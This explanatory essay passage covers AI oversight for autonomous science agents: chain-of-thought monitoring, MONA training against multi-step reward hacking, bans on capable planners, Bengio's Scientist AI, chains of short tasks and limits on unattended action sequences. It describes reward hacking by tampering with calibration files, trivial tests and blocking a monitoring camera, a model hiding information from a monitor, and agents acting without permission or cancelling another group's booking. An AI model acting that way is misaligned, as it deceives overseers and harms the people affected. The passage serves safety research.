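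The monitor may not have taught the model to hide information. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model got a higher reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is also old by now, and the task was designed to reward hidden information.

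As of late 2026, an agent's reasoning can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. The reasoning people see may also be edited, as it was in the published record of the TEMPO project. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that displayed reasoning helps only if people can keep up with it and understand it, so the chemist still faces her 83 hours.

### Training an agent on plans that people understand

The methods described so far all try to catch bad behaviour in an already trained agent. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) instead trains agents so that they don't learn some of that behaviour. Rohin Shah, the MONA paper's senior author, doubts that training will produce dangerous long-term goals by default.

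It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through several steps that together produce a result its designers would not want. Suppose developers reward the electrolyte agent for high conductivity readings. On Monday it changes a calibration file so that every later reading comes out too high, and on Friday it collects the reward. An overseer might not object to Monday's change because it looks like routine maintenance.

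Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected total of later rewards

where r is the immediate reward. Friday's reward therefore strengthens Monday's behaviour. MONA uses

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the work. She makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to.

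Suppose an honest recalibration on Monday leads to a reward of 4 on Friday, and the altered file leads to 10. Neither earns any reward on Monday. Ordinary training favours the altered file. Under MONA, the overseer gives the honest recalibration a 3 because she can see why it is useful, and the altered file a 0 because she can't see what it is for. Training now favours the recalibration, even though she never worked out that the altered file was a trick.

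An agent trained this way can still read its results and change its plans in response. When the overseer judges Tuesday's step, she can consider Monday's results. MONA only prevents later rewards from strengthening earlier actions. The agent therefore learns to look ahead in ways that make sense to the overseer.

### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In the loan task, the model trained with MONA did not use nationality. It scored lower than the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but about as high as it could without that information.

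In a programming task, the model wrote tests for a problem and then code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they covered the problem poorly. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, so that trivial code would pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote code that worked better.

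The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push two boxes in for a double reward. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers let the agent optimise over more steps, it became more likely to block the camera.

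The overseer has to base her approval on whether a plan looks good in advance. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers instead based approval on the results when a fixed copy of the model finished the job. The agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries, because the hidden information led to better decisions and so earned more approval.

Judging every step would take a person a lot of time, so developers would probably train a model to imitate her. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this on a small scale. In the original project's released results, agents cheated in 91.5% of attempts after ordinary training and in none after MONA with perfect approval. With Heath's best learned overseer, agents did not cheat either, but they did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Agents that get so little done also have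 few chances to cheat. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, so the agents may have just needed more training.

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as code that checks which test is running and prints the expected answer. The agent also still gains by making each action look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately. For the electrolyte agent, a step might be a batch of experiments with a stated purpose, since a month's work is too much to judge at once and weighing out one powder is too little to have a purpose of its own.

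In January 2025, the researchers who developed MONA recommended better monitoring instead of MONA for the systems of the time, because those systems were too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to do much harm. The incidents at OpenAI make that reason weaker today, but MONA can also make an agent less capable, and developers would still have to weigh that against the benefit. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move.

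### Approving a step whose value nobody knows

Nobody can predict how most research steps will turn out, but MONA may still suit research because the chemist can judge whether an experiment is worth running. She can approve a long shot such as TEMPO if the test costs little and a success would be valuable. Expected improvement, the rule that chose between electrolyte mixtures A and B, also gives weight to experiments that are unlikely to succeed. Her estimates can also be rough. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers could add a lot of noise to the overseer's judgement and still find a planning horizon at which the agent did the task well without cheating.

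She will have more trouble with a line of work that makes no sense to her. Bisht and colleagues recall that in 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with a symmetry that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for years, and he received the Nobel Prize for it 29 years after the observation. An overseer who shared the field's opinion in 1982 would have given a low score to any plan to keep studying that pattern.

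A wider range of overseers might help. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that developers could use research teams or prediction markets to judge an agent's plans, since approval during training doesn't have to be quick. Some members of a team might have seen promise in Shechtman's pattern. But traders in a prediction market on the agent's eventual reward may notice a trick that will raise the reward and bid the price up without telling anyone.

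Ordinary training would not necessarily do better than MONA with discoveries like Shechtman's. AlphaGo could learn from a huge number of games, each with a clear winner. An agent that studies a strange crystal may get no clear result for years, and Shah expects developers to train on attempts that last a month at most. Within that month, developers could train the agent only on an easy measurement or somebody's opinion of whether the work is promising. MONA may therefore give up less in slow sciences than it would in Go, because the final outcomes it ignores would rarely arrive in time to train the agent.

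## Does long scientific work require agents with long-term goals?

A laboratory might not need an agent with a year-long goal. SAMPLE, the protein-engineering system, ran for about six months on Bayesian optimisation, which in its standard form looks only one experiment ahead. The long-term goal, a more heat-tolerant enzyme, belonged to the people who set the system up. Researchers disagree about whether the electrolyte search, which is much less structured, could work the same way, and about whether anyone should build an agent that could run the whole search alone.

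### Banning the most capable planners

Cohen and colleagues would ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They expect such an agent to pass any safety test, so they want governments to act before one exists rather than wait for one to fail a test. They propose mandatory reporting by developers and strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents.

Regulators would then have to recognise a dangerous system in advance. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025), Cohen and colleagues would count a system as dangerously capable if developers train it "with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". They don't say how much is enough, and the only specific measure they suggest is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

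Training compute is easy to estimate but is a poor measure of planning ability. A common rule multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 4 × 10^25 operations, which puts an ordinary language model above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act. A scaffold that runs a tree search can make a smaller, already trained model much better at planning without adding to its training compute. Osogami also points out that an agent can store the results of one search for later use, or train its model on good plans so that it no longer needs to search. A limit on training compute would not detect a scaffold that gives a model a year-long goal.

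Supporters of the ban could reply that a threshold may cover some harmless systems as long as it covers all the dangerous ones, and that regulators can check computing power before a model exists. This reply works for the Llama example, but not for the smaller model with a powerful search. The ban would also not apply to today's laboratory agents, since an agent that gives up on an idea after a few weak experiments doesn't plan better than people. It would start to affect science when agents became much better planners, which is also when they would be most useful.

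### An AI that explains and predicts

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the proposal for the ban, is also trying to build an alternative. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own. It consists of a world model, which generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer.

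The world model gives each theory a weight:

weight = 2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Dividing each weight by the total gives the theory's probability. The first factor favours simple theories, and the second favours theories that fit the data.

Suppose a sample in the electrolyte search conducts badly, and the system considers two theories: the crystal itself blocks lithium ions, or the crystal conducts well but ions get stuck at the boundaries between grains. The second theory takes two more bits to state, so it starts with a quarter of the weight of the first, which makes the initial probabilities 80% and 20%. If such a low reading had a 30% chance under the first theory and a 90% chance under the second, multiplying gives weights of 0.24 and 0.18, or probabilities of 57% and 43%.

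The chemist asks whether pressing the powder into a denser pellet would help. The first theory gives this a 10% chance and the second gives it 80%. The inference machine averages these estimates, weighted by how probable each theory is, and outputs 40%. Using only the more likely theory would give 10%, which would be overconfident. A real search would involve too many theories to average one by one, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average.

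The same probabilities can help choose experiments. The system would look for the largest information gain, which is how much a result is expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories. With two theories at 57% and 43%, the uncertainty is 0.99 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Whether or not the denser pellet helps, one theory will end up at about 86% and the uncertainty will fall to 0.59 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.4 bits. Measuring the old pellet again would provide no information if both theories predict the same reading.

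This rule doesn't depend on which result would be better. Expected improvement, the rule in the earlier example of Bayesian optimisation, favours mixtures that might beat the current best, whereas under information gain an experiment that shows the whole family of compounds is hopeless can score just as highly. Bengio and colleagues would train a second network to suggest informative experiments, have the Scientist AI screen them for danger, and leave people to carry them out. The results would go into the data, and the cycle would repeat.

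They also explain how someone could turn this system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers automatically, and including the new observations in the next question. The research cycle looks similar, except that people perform the experiments and the questions concern which theory is true rather than how to get a result. Even then, Bengio and colleagues warn that a system seeking information could try to tamper with the source of that information, so the questions have to rule this out.

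### Could a predictor have hidden aims?

A system that only answers questions can still influence the people who read its answers. If its developers rewarded it for long-term accuracy, for example, it might learn to give answers that make the world easier to predict. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) rule out any training signal that depends on what happens after people receive an answer.

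They also want the training data to separate facts from claims. If a paper states that a compound conducts well, the data would record that the paper makes this claim, and the system would have to estimate whether it is true. The system could then learn from human writing without copying the writers' opinions or aims.

The paper's main result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

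P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group that does about equally well on the training objective, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the most that training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those answers.

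The theorem is only as reassuring as those two arguments, and it leaves out much of what could go wrong in a laboratory. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as the predictor wrongly judging two chemicals to be compatible. Nor does it cover deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent that someone builds on top of the predictor. In the electrolyte search, that agent would be the part that could cancel another group's furnace booking.

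Nobody has shown a full Scientist AI working. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had tried their proposed methods only on short theories in particular fields. In September, LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in new funding from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, from November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks other systems' risky actions.

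Wiblin reports the criticism that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading models are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that it would have the same kinds of alignment failure as agents. Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such extensions as current research. If they succeed, laboratories may get a safer agent. But this work also suggests that even the main supporters of non-agentic AI expect people to want agents.

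### When does a chain of short tasks become an agent?

Another option is to use systems that act but give each one a short job. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that very capable AI could consist of many services, each of which does a bounded task with limited resources and then ends. Together, these services could provide the benefits of general intelligence without anyone building a single agent that pursues its own long-term goals.

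In the electrolyte search, one service might read papers on halides for an hour and write a summary. Another would rank 50 compounds, a third would plan a synthesis, and each would stop after delivering its result. None would have a reason to prevent a shutdown next month, because its work would be over by then.

But the services need to share their results, or each would start from nothing. Suppose they use a common file, and a planning service reads it every evening to choose the next day's tasks. By June the file shows that the best compound needs six days in the furnace and that another group has booked the furnace for the week. The planner creates a task called "obtain furnace time for batch 90". The service that takes on this task runs for four minutes and has no aims beyond it, but it finds that the booking system lets it cancel the other group's booking, and does so.

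Here the chain as a whole has become a long-term agent. The year-long goal is in the file and in the planner's rule for choosing tasks, so it persists after each service ends. If the planner ranks tasks by how much they raise the chance of finding an electrolyte by December, preventing a stop helps its goal as much as it would help that of a single agent with a year to go, even if no service runs for longer than a day.

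If the chemist instead chose each task herself, she would keep the distant goal in mind and the services would receive only the next job. Kosmos chooses its own next tasks, whereas DiscoveryAgent can leave that choice to a scientist. Both divide their work into short tasks, so the division alone doesn't determine whether a system has a long goal horizon.

Bounded services still have an advantage when software does the planning. Any plan that lasts longer than one service has to be stored in the shared file, where people can look for it. If developers train each service only on its own task, training never rewards it for preparing something that becomes useful only months later. This is close to the idea behind MONA. However, after a year the file will be too long to read in full, and a service may follow an old entry without access to the reasons for it.

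### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami proposes regulating agents by how many actions they take in a row without a person, regardless of how developers trained them, because actions that are each safe in normal circumstances may not be safe when thousands are combined. Regulators would begin by allowing only short sequences. Agents could take T actions before stopping for a person once there was good evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk.

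A developer would tell the regulator which actions the agent may take, what its limit is, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe. Small internal steps, such as producing a single word, need not count. When agents hand work to one another, their actions would count together as one connected graph, so the furnace example would be one long sequence and the four-minute service would not get a new allowance of actions.

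This fits the problem better than training compute does, but actions are hard to count. If an agent writes one program that runs 384 chemical reactions, as in the Gemini project, that could count as one action or 384. A routine measurement and a cancelled booking also get the same weight in a count. Osogami accepts that length is not a direct measure of risk and argues only that longer sequences allow more dangerous possibilities. The proposal also doesn't address separate agents that end up working together by chance.

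Gathering enough evidence would be a bigger obstacle for long projects. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 causes a serious event, a developer needs about 3,000 runs without such an event. With 100 agents working at once, this takes 30 days if each run lasts a day and 30 years if each lasts a year. Osogami says the rule slows the growth of autonomy intentionally. But under a strict version of it, no laboratory would get permission for a year of unattended work within a normal research career unless regulators accepted evidence from shorter runs.

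Osogami was responding to rules that depend mainly on training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, as the paper quoted it in 2025, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having high-impact capabilities, and its provider has duties such as supplying technical documentation. The threshold is the same whether a model answers one question or works unattended for months. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and a model's level of autonomy is one of the criteria it considers. In the US, President Biden's 2023 executive order also used training compute, but President Trump later revoked it.

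### Widening access in stages

OpenAI is already building agents that work alone for very long periods. Its voluntary policy is to start with a small group of users under close monitoring and expand access as it fixes the problems they reveal. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and its long-running model did fail in ways that the tests had missed.

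Starting small also limits the damage, because fewer agents working fewer hours will usually cause fewer serious events. For the same reason, a small first stage will usually miss a rare problem, so staged access is much better at finding common failures than rare and severe ones.

A developer also can't take back everything an agent does. Six later record entries in the NanoGPT speedrun cited the submission that OpenAI's model had made without permission. One of these came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which read the submission while another company was testing the model. Sharing this submission did no harm because it was only a better way to train a small model, but a recipe for a dangerous chemical could have spread just as easily. The attack on Hugging Face in July happened during an evaluation, so even testing before wider access needs strong safeguards.

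Cohen and colleagues would object more generally that a sufficiently capable agent could behave well at every stage until it had enough access to misbehave. OpenAI's experience doesn't answer this objection, because its model didn't hide what it was doing. Pausing and fixing agents seems to work when they fail often and openly, as that one did.

### What would science lose?

The usual argument against AI tools that wait for people is that companies using them would lose to companies using agents. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that an agent is faster because it acts on its own conclusions, and learns better because it can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

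Waiting for a person's approval slows some projects much more than others. Suppose a project has 125 stages and a chemist takes eight hours on average to approve the next one. The waiting adds about 42 days. If every stage is a four-day experiment, the project takes 542 days instead of 500, an increase of 8%. If every stage is a one-hour computing job, the project takes 1,125 hours instead of 125, nine times as long. The pressure to remove people from approvals should therefore be much stronger in software than in a chemistry laboratory.

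Little evidence so far suggests that removing people also improves the science. The protein model that DiscoveryAgent built with a scientist's guidance did slightly better than the one it built alone, although each approach had only one run. In the Gemini project, chemists had to work out why the first round had failed. These comparisons could change as models improve, and an agent that is slightly worse but far cheaper might still be the better choice.

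A predictor or a chain of short tasks could most easily miss work whose benefits come much later. In January, an agent with a goal for the year might order a test cell that takes 12 weeks to arrive, because it expects to need one in April. A system that only looks for the best next experiment would have no reason to order it. But the chemist can ask a short-lived service to list what the project is likely to need in the spring, then place the order herself. Her question supplies the long-term goal, and the service doesn't have to keep it after answering. She would still miss any preparation she didn't think to ask about.

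*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* describes a similar division of work. The AI would keep reviewing hypotheses as results arrive and record which hypothesis led to each result. Scientists would choose which experiments to run. For the electrolyte search, this would keep most of the benefit of a system that reviews results continuously. But if the chemist took a two-week holiday, the furnace might stand empty until she came back.
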